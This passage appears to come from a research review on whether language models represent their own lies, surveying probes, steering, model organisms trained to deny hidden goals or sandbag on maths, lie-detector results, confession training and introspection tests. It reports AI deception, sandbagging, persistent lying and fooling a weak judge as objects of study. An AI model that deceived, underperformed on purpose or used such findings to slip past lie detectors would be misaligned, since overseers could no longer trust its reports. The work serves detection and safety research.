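The labels may explain some of this asymmetry. The system prompt determined the labels of the instructed examples, so a probe trained on them could reach 1.000 by detecting the instruction to lie. A probe trained on unprompted lies had no instruction to detect, so its success on instructed lies is more informative. It must be detecting something else that both kinds of lie share.

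That might be the mark the override account requires, or it might be something more superficial. In scenarios where the model has a reason to deceive, the honest reply usually discloses bad news, while the deceptive one sounds more cheerful or changes the subject. Both settings would share this difference in content. Researchers could check by keeping a deceptive reply word for word and changing the fact in the system prompt so that the reply becomes true. The probe's output should then change if it detects falsehood, but not if it detects tone or topic.

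At the last token of the prompt, before an unprompted lie began, a probe trained to predict whether the model was about to deceive had a balanced accuracy of 0.530, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. This seems to count against an override account, on which the model first decides to lie and then does so, but the model might settle on the lie, and register it, only when it reaches the sentence that matters. These replies run to many words, and software picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to an honest reply in one run and a deceptive one in another. In that case, no probe could predict the outcome in advance. A one-word answer like "Sydney" leaves no room for a later decision, because anything that causes the lie has to be present before the word.

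Steering showed the opposite asymmetry, with directions from instructed prompts generally working better than those from unprompted lies. The most effective directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the probes had found little. Under prompts that gave the model a motive to fabricate but no order to do so, adding an instructed direction raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the direction from unprompted lies raised it to 45.9. An explicit order to fabricate produced a score of 92.8, so the instructed direction may work as a substitute for the order.

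Subtracting the direction derived from instructed prompts made 97 per cent of unprompted fabrications honest, and subtracting the one derived from unprompted lies made 86 per cent honest. But subtracting random directions also made 35 per cent honest, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 29 replies. The two kinds of lie seem to respond to some of the same interventions, which a probe alone couldn't show. They may not share a representation of falsehood, though, since making the model more forthcoming in general would stop both.

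Unprompted lies can also be hard to recognise from the outside. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that detectors with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on prompted deception scored only 0.53 to 0.72 on unprompted deception. They caution that the missed lies were subtle, and that several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did.

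### Moving the order from the prompt to the weights

Cooney and colleagues took models that lied when instructed and trained them to lie without the instruction. They first wrote a system prompt that described a hidden behaviour and told the model to deny it. They collected the model's replies under this prompt and had a second model edit them lightly. Then they removed the prompt and fine-tuned the original model on the edited replies, which put the effects of the instruction into its weights.

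The study had 13 usable model organisms, which are models trained to show a behaviour so that researchers can study it. They covered seven hidden behaviours in two versions of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. One type deliberately does badly at maths questions in English, and another invents academic citations when asked about AI safety. The test questions ask directly about the model's hidden behaviour, and the control questions ask about behaviours it doesn't have.

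To check that a model held the hidden belief and wasn't just reciting a denial, the researchers gave it tasks outside its training where the belief was relevant but not asked about. The models trained to think that the user was a man or a woman acted on this in 60 per cent of cases in the older version and 78 per cent in the newer one. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles. This is better evidence of belief than there is for most model organisms, but a belief that appears in 60 per cent of relevant cases could be absent from some of the conversations where the model denies it.

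For comparison, Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 models to lie about trivia that they could answer correctly. The prompts used 64 different ways of inducing a lie, including pressure, role-play and direct orders. Detectors generally did better on more capable models. They fitted three detectors separately for each model, including each trained liar, so a drop in accuracy can't come from applying an old detector to a changed network. Two were probes described earlier: one that learned from honest and dishonest instructions, and one that reads the answer to "Did you lie?". The third asks 50 unrelated yes/no questions after the statement and looks for changes in how strongly the model favours "yes". These are the medians:

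| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fall looks worse in balanced accuracy than in AUROC because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold between "lie" and "honest", which Cooney and colleagues set on ordinary conversations, while AUROC depends only on the ranking. The instruction probe's threshold had become useless, but its AUROC of 0.75 means that it still often ranked lies above honest answers, so the signal had weakened but not disappeared.

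The detectors may do worse on the trained liars because training changes how a model represents a lie, or because these models told a different kind of lie. They denied things about themselves, while the prompted models misstated trivia. To separate these explanations, Cooney and colleagues recreated the behaviour of the models that hide the user's gender, using the original system prompt without fine-tuning. The instruction probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so training can't explain their drop. The "Did you lie?" probe recovered to a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The evidence points to fine-tuning as the cause only for this detector, and only for one of the hidden behaviours.

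If fine-tuning does weaken this probe's signal, the trained model may represent its denial less clearly as a lie. The denial may have become closer to a reflex, like the answer of the model that says the sky is green. Another explanation is that the probe partly relied on the instruction to lie, which is absent from the trained model's prompt. This second explanation is compatible with the override account, because the fault would be in the probe. If the first is right, the account might hold for instructed lies but fail for some trained ones.

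A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but the researchers' check for beliefs favours this kind of detector.

Other experiments suggest that models trained to lie still contain the information. *The Geometry of Lies* used a version of Llama fine-tuned to know the user's gender and deny it. When the knowledge direction was built and read inside this model, it separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.861. The AUROC was 0.629 when the original Llama read the same conversations. This comparison controls for the text, since only the fine-tuned model had been trained on the secret. But random directions could reach 0.824, and the same test on Mistral gave 0.440.

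Hollinsworth and colleagues got much stronger results with a larger probe and more data. They trained it on about 153,000 conversations, most of which contained statements that could be checked against the conversation itself. They then tested it on two model organisms that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same denial is a lie from that model and honest from the other. With the written reasoning removed, the probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold fixed in advance, it caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. They say that their probes also work well in Cooney and colleagues' setting, which suggests that the earlier failures were due more to the detectors than to the models.

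This is good evidence that a trained liar's activations show whether its denial is false, but weaker evidence that the model represents the denial as false. The probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. Unlike a linear probe, it could take "this is my goal" from one place and "no" from another, and detect the conflict on its own.

### Does training on falsehoods teach a model to lie?

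Training gives another way to test whether a network represents its own false answers as dishonest. If it does, training it on those answers might make it more dishonest about other things. Emergent misalignment may spread from narrow training to unrelated answers in a similar way, because the model takes the harmful examples as evidence of a bad character.

Researchers had Qwen 2.5 32B read 400 blog posts, reason about the evidence in each, and then state the author's gender. It was wrong 29 per cent of the time. They fine-tuned some copies of the model on its correct answers and others on incorrect answers, which were either its own errors or correct answers with the last word swapped, so that an argument for "female" ended in "male".

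They then tested the copies on questions about subjects the Chinese government censors. Four of the fine-tuned copies repeated the government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model, but training on true answers had almost the same effect as training on false ones. The result was the same for Gemma 3 27B.

The model may not have known these answers were wrong, in which case training on them would have taught it a mistake and not a lie. To check, the researchers selected 34 responses that argued persuasively for the wrong gender and used a probe to look for the right one in the model's activations from before it began to reason. The probe identified the right gender in 74 per cent of them. Training on these responses made the model somewhat more evasive about censored subjects than the other kinds of training did, but it had no effect on MASK, the test of lying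 under pressure.

This counts a little against the override account, at least for this kind of falsehood. But the model was guessing a stranger's gender from a blog post, and had to answer even when unsure. If a probe's reading differs from such a guess, that may only mean the evidence pointed both ways, as in many of the disagreements that Liu and colleagues found. "Sydney" is different, because the model reliably answers "Canberra" when asked plainly. The corresponding experiment would fine-tune one copy of a model to give false answers to questions it always gets right, and another to give false answers to questions it can't answer, then compare how honest the two copies are about everything else.

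## Can a model tell us that it lied?

A user types "Tell a lie: what is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Sydney". She then asks whether it lied, and it answers "Yes". The model could have arrived at this reply in at least four ways:

1. It rereads the conversation, which contains an order to lie.
2. It compares "Sydney" with what it knows about Australia, as it would check a stranger's answer.
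3. It draws on the internal state that produced "Sydney", for instance a representation of that answer as false.
4. It learned in training to admit faults when someone asks about them.

A model asked whether it lied can reread the conversation or use its internal state, and only the second is introspection. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) defines introspection as an accurate report on one's own internal states that depends causally on those states and that an outsider couldn't make without special access to them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) calls a report faithful if it is accurate, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. A "yes" based on rereading is faithful, but anyone who can see the conversation could give it.

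If a model can still see the order to lie when it is asked whether it lied, a "yes" fits all four explanations. Deleting the order rules out only the explanation that the model reread it. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) told models to give false answers and to rate how likely each answer was to be correct, on a scale with a minimum of 0.05. In one set of scenarios, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B rated their own falsehoods between 0.050 and 0.070 on average. When the researchers showed each model the question and its answer in a new conversation, without the order, the ratings were between 0.050 and 0.054. These models could therefore recognise the falsehoods just as confidently without access to how they had produced them.

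A test for introspection needs two conversations in which the model sees the same words when questioned about its answer, but gave that answer for different reasons. In the first, researchers tell the model to lie about cities and be truthful about animals, and it answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. In the second, they tell it to lie about animals and be truthful about cities, but alter its representation of Australia's capital so that it answers "Sydney" by mistake. They then undo the alteration, stop the model from attending to the instructions, and ask in both cases, "Did you believe that when you said it?" The model can still attend to the activations it stored while processing the original question and its answer.

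A model that relied on rereading, checking or habit would give the same reply in both conversations. If it usually answered "no" in the first and "yes" in the second, it would have to be using information it had stored earlier. Both instructions mention lying, so a trace of the word alone couldn't explain the difference, although a trace of the rule "lie about cities" still might.

The alteration could also cause some general disruption that the model notices. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) uses three controls that would suit this design: sham runs that change nothing, random changes that disrupt the model about as much as the real one, and an observer model that sees only the text. A report is evidence of introspection only if it does better than these controls.

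### What models answer when asked

A model that has lied often keeps lying. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, ordered GPT-3.5 to lie and then asked follow-up questions. It maintained its lies in more than 80 per cent of cases, although nobody had told it to. It could have admitted the falsehood just by rereading the conversation or checking its answer, so a denial doesn't show that a model lacks the information. GPT-3.5 may have been hiding the lie, or it may have applied the order to lie to the follow-up questions too.

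Models report their lies more readily when asked to judge a transcript. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested Claude models in five settings where they say false things, including some where they had been fine-tuned to do so. Asking a model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82, better than more complicated methods such as truth probes. The AUROC rose to 0.88 when the judge was a model fine-tuned on unrelated examples of honesty.

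These results are useful for detecting lies, but judging a transcript doesn't require introspection. A model that can solve a maths problem can find the mistake in a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. The models also hadn't been trained to defend their lies when asked to act as lie detectors.

In one of the five settings, the model had learned to do worse at maths unless the prompt contained a password. When Wang and colleagues let it continue the conversation after its solution, it admitted that 77 per cent of its wrong solutions were wrong, but it also said this of about 40 per cent of its correct solutions. If half of its solutions were wrong, about a third of its admissions would be false.

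Llama 3.3 70B also confesses to things it hasn't done. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of the model about hidden aims and behaviours that it had no training in. It falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions in one set and on 3 of 11 in a second set, which was about deliberately underperforming on tests. A third set covered four behaviours, such as inventing citations, and the model falsely confessed on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the questions about each. Two Qwen models confessed on at most 2.5 per cent of the same questions.

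Llama's answers also depended on the wording. It answered "yes" when asked whether it had a "hidden objective", but not when asked whether it had a "secret objective". Cooney and colleagues put the same questions to a version of Llama that other researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden objective, and got the same answers. The fine-tuned model's "yes" was true, but the ordinary model also answered "yes", so we can't use that answer to tell whether a model has a hidden objective.

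Asking a model to predict its behaviour has similar problems. Asad and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B two of its own responses to the same prompt, one deceptive and one not, and asked which it would be more likely to give. They then fine-tuned it on nearly 22,000 examples in which the target answer was the unethical one of two options. After the fine-tuning, it picked the deceptive response in 48.2% of cases on one set of scenarios, up from 8.8%, and in 73.5% on another, up from 31.0%. The model may have known that its behaviour had changed, or it may have just picked the worse of the two options, as it had been trained to do.

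The same model recognised its deceptive responses as deceptive 88 to 95 per cent of the time before this training and 95 to 99 per cent afterwards. Asad and colleagues also trained probes that detected this recognition in the model's activations with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96, but they found no evidence of it while the model was writing the responses. If that holds up, the model can recognise its deception when it looks back at what it wrote, but did not register it at the time. That would count against the override account for these responses, although failing to find a signal is weaker evidence than finding one.

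Some trained falsehoods aren't recognised even afterwards.

Asad and colleagues used models from Liars' Bench that had learned to answer yes/no questions wrongly whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. When the trigger was present, versions of Gemma and Qwen rated their false answers as likely to be correct, at 0.844 and 0.866 on average. The models may have believed these answers in that context, or they may have learned to say whatever fits the answer they just gave.

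### Training a model to confess

Developers can also teach models to confess. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed and whether it followed them. During training, OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the main answer, so training did not penalize the model for admitting a fault.

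In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. That average includes cases where the model behaved well, so it must have failed to confess in a higher share of the cases where it broke its instructions.

In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, although some of the counts are wrong, and then confesses that it didn't meet the requirement. It can find this out by counting the words in its letter. OpenAI reports that confessions also work when the model gives its main answer without any written reasoning, so they don't depend on the model rereading its reasoning. But the model can still compare its answer with the request.

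OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that the model could fool. Its main answers got better at fooling the judge, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed nearly every time it had broken an instruction. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is easier than inventing a consistent story. This is a good reason to expect honest confessions, but it doesn't show whether the evidence comes from the transcript or from the model's internal state.

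This kind of confession also isn't designed for instructed lies. A model that answers "Sydney" after "Tell a lie" has done what the user asked, so it could honestly say it has nothing to confess.

### When the model writes down its plan

Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and this text sometimes contains both the truth and a plan to deny it. In an example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, partly written by GPT-3.5, the speaker thinks that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that he is supposed to lie, and answers "Rome". When someone asks whether the answer is accurate, he thinks that it is false, decides to defend the lie, and says that it is accurate.

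Suppose a model writes "The capital is Canberra, but I should lie" before answering "Sydney". The text it processes when it chooses its answer now includes the truth, the instruction and the conflict between them. We can see a sign of the falsehood in that text without using a probe. If the text also causes the answer, the model is doing what the override account describes, but partly in the written text instead of inside the network. Prompts that asked for this kind of reasoning made GPT-3.5 lie much more often, which suggests that the text does affect the answer.

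However, a model's written reasoning doesn't prove how it reached its answer. Ferrara cites research in which models' written reasoning was wrong about what had caused their answers. A model could choose "Sydney" for one reason and write a plausible explanation that played no part in the choice.

Developers can also train a model to write such reasoning. To make their gender-hiding models, Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt that called for explicit reasoning about knowing the user's gender and denying it. So when one of the fine-tuned models writes "I do know the user is female", it may be reciting a learned line. The feminine forms in its French translations are better evidence that it knows, because reciting a learned line wouldn't explain them.

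Researchers could edit the reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. If they change the sentence to "The capital is Sydney, but I should lie", a model that relies on its reasoning should avoid "Sydney" and might say "Canberra", while a model that ignores it may still say "Sydney". Neither result would show how the same model lies when it has to answer in one word.

### Noticing a change in the activations

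A more direct test of introspection is to change a model's activations and ask whether it detects the change. Jack Lindsey did this with Anthropic's models in 2025 by adding a direction that represents a concept to their activations. The models sometimes reported that something was unusual and occasionally named the concept.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. They fixed the first exchange of a conversation in advance to prevent the model from inferring the answer from its own text. While the model processed that exchange, they added a concept such as "death" or "bread" to layers 21 to 42. They then removed the concept and asked the model whether anyone had injected a thought. The visible words were the same with and without the injection, so the model could detect it only through its stored activations.

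With a plain question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might detect earlier changes to its activations, the probability was 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. The document raised the probability much more when there was an injection, so it didn't just make the model more willing to say "yes".

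The model could also identify some of the concepts from a list of nine. In the best condition it was right 99.9 per cent of the time for "programming" and 89 per cent for "death", but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

Some controls were less reassuring. The injections hardly affected answers to easy factual questions, but they shifted answers to questions based on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, these answers shifted more than answers to the question about injected thoughts. The document's effect also varied across models. It reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

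The logit lens showed that the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 per cent in Qwen's layers 58 to 62, but dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. A model can thus deny an injection even though a signal for the right answer is present shortly before the output. The same might happen when a model denies having lied.

Ferrara found no introspection in the reports of eight smaller models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He altered activations at various places in the models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over the main set of 11,216 paired trials, their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. He also ruled out any advantage over guessing of more than 0.15 percentage points.

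The two models he examined most closely still contained information about whether they had been altered. A linear probe could distinguish altered runs from sham runs with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer about whether something had changed on every trial that could be scored, but its stated confidence was lower after a real alteration and separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647.

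These results conflict less than they seem to. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model also performed at chance when asked the plain question. They measured small changes in the probability of "yes", while Ferrara mostly scored the word itself. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used larger models. Together, the studies suggest that information about a model's internal state often doesn't show up in its answer, and that the model's size and the prompt can affect whether it does.

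Training can make a model's reports depend on its internal state. Ferrara tested a model fine-tuned to report this kind of alteration, and it correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. The test used directions the model hadn't seen in training. Confession training might do the same for reports of lying, but showing this would require a test in which the transcript doesn't reveal whether the model lied.

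### Reports that share a cause with the behaviour

An injected concept comes from outside the model, whereas a lie comes from the model's own computation. Atkinson and colleagues came closer to this by studying preferences that a model had learned. They trained a version of Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters. For example, Gregor Samsa had to choose between washing machines, and his hidden preferences gave each machine a score:

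score = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

Here each x is a feature such as noise or price, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each p is how much Gregor cares about it. The training data contained only choices, not the values of p. The researchers asked the model to state these values in a separate conversation, so that it couldn't work them out by rereading its choices.

The researchers measured faithfulness as the correlation between the values the model stated and those that best explained its choices. After 1,000 training steps the model already chose well, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. Faithfulness rose to 0.83 after 3,000 steps, although the researchers had never trained the model to describe its preferences.

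Starting from these two versions, they then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to making choices and how much to describing the preferences. The two sets of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. This suggests that a faithful report and the choices it describes rely partly on the same components, as they should if the report is grounded.

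All the faithful models started from the later version and all the unfaithful ones from the earlier version, so the similarity could reflect the starting point rather than faithfulness. But a second result supports the same conclusion. Preferences stored in earlier layers seem easier for a model to report. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller Qwen model, it described its preferences much more accurately than when they trained later layers too.

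Researchers could make the same comparison between answering "Sydney" and answering "Yes, I lied". Shared components wouldn't be enough, because both answers may depend on the fact that Canberra is the capital. A model that checks its answer as it would check a stranger's would use that fact too. The shared components would have to represent the conflict between the fact and the answer.

### Writing one thing while representing another

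Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal representations that a model can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, adds one step to the logit lens:

probabilities at layer l = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The matrix J describes how a small change in the activations h at that layer affects the last layer, on average over 1,000 texts, at the same token and later ones. The result is a list of words that the activations make the model more likely to say, either next or later.

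The words on this list influence what Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

They also split the model's representations of concepts into a part that the lens can read and a part that it can't. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. But swapping it for another concept's readable part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 per cent.

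Claude can also keep one thing in mind while writing another. The researchers asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, and in the middle of the word "crookedly" the lens showed "orange" and "lemon". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". So a model can represent something that it never writes, as a liar needs to. But copying a sentence isn't asserting it, and thinking about citrus fruits doesn't contradict a sentence about a painting.

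Some other readouts come closer to labeling the model's own words. The lens can show "fictional" when Claude plays another character, and "BUT" when researchers prefill an answer that goes against Claude's preferences. In a model disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". "Fictional" fits the role account quite well, since the model seems to represent that it is speaking for someone else.

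For an instructed lie, researchers would look for words such as "false" on the list just before the model writes "Sydney". But the instruction to lie could itself put "lie" on the list. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can be almost as effective as telling the model to focus on it. Researchers would therefore need to compare the readout with one from a prompt that mentions lying but asks for the truth.

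Researchers could then ask the model whether it lied, and remove the direction for "false" while it answers. If it said "no" but could still name Canberra as the capital, this would be evidence that its usual "yes" depended on an internal signal for "false" that it had produced while lying.

### Would a truthful report show experience?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the representations that their lens can read with access consciousness. Information is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action. Global workspace theory explains this access by a limited shared store that many brain processes can read. On such a theory, a model would be aware of its lie in this sense only if the fact that "Sydney" is false were available to the model in this way, and not just readable by a probe.

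Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. A model told to lie about Australia's capital would have to represent both that Canberra is the capital and that it believes this while answering something else. If the model reread the instruction or checked its answer, that wouldn't show that it represents its own belief.

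Even a grounded report of a lie wouldn't show that the model has a subjective experience of lying. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether access brings subjective experience, and they point out several differences from the brain. For example, the sharing they describe happens within a single pass through the network, while the theory of the brain involves signals that travel back and forth. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, took up the question in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after exchanges with one of the Anthropic researchers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

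Ferrara's fine-tuned model illustrates why reports are weak evidence of experience. Models like it couldn't report a change in their activations before the training, but afterwards this one could, almost perfectly. If accurate reports established experience, a little fine-tuning would have created experience. Inaccurate reports don't rule experience out either, since people give them too. Psychologists have found that people sometimes invent reasons for what they do, and can fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the outcome of a choice they have just made.
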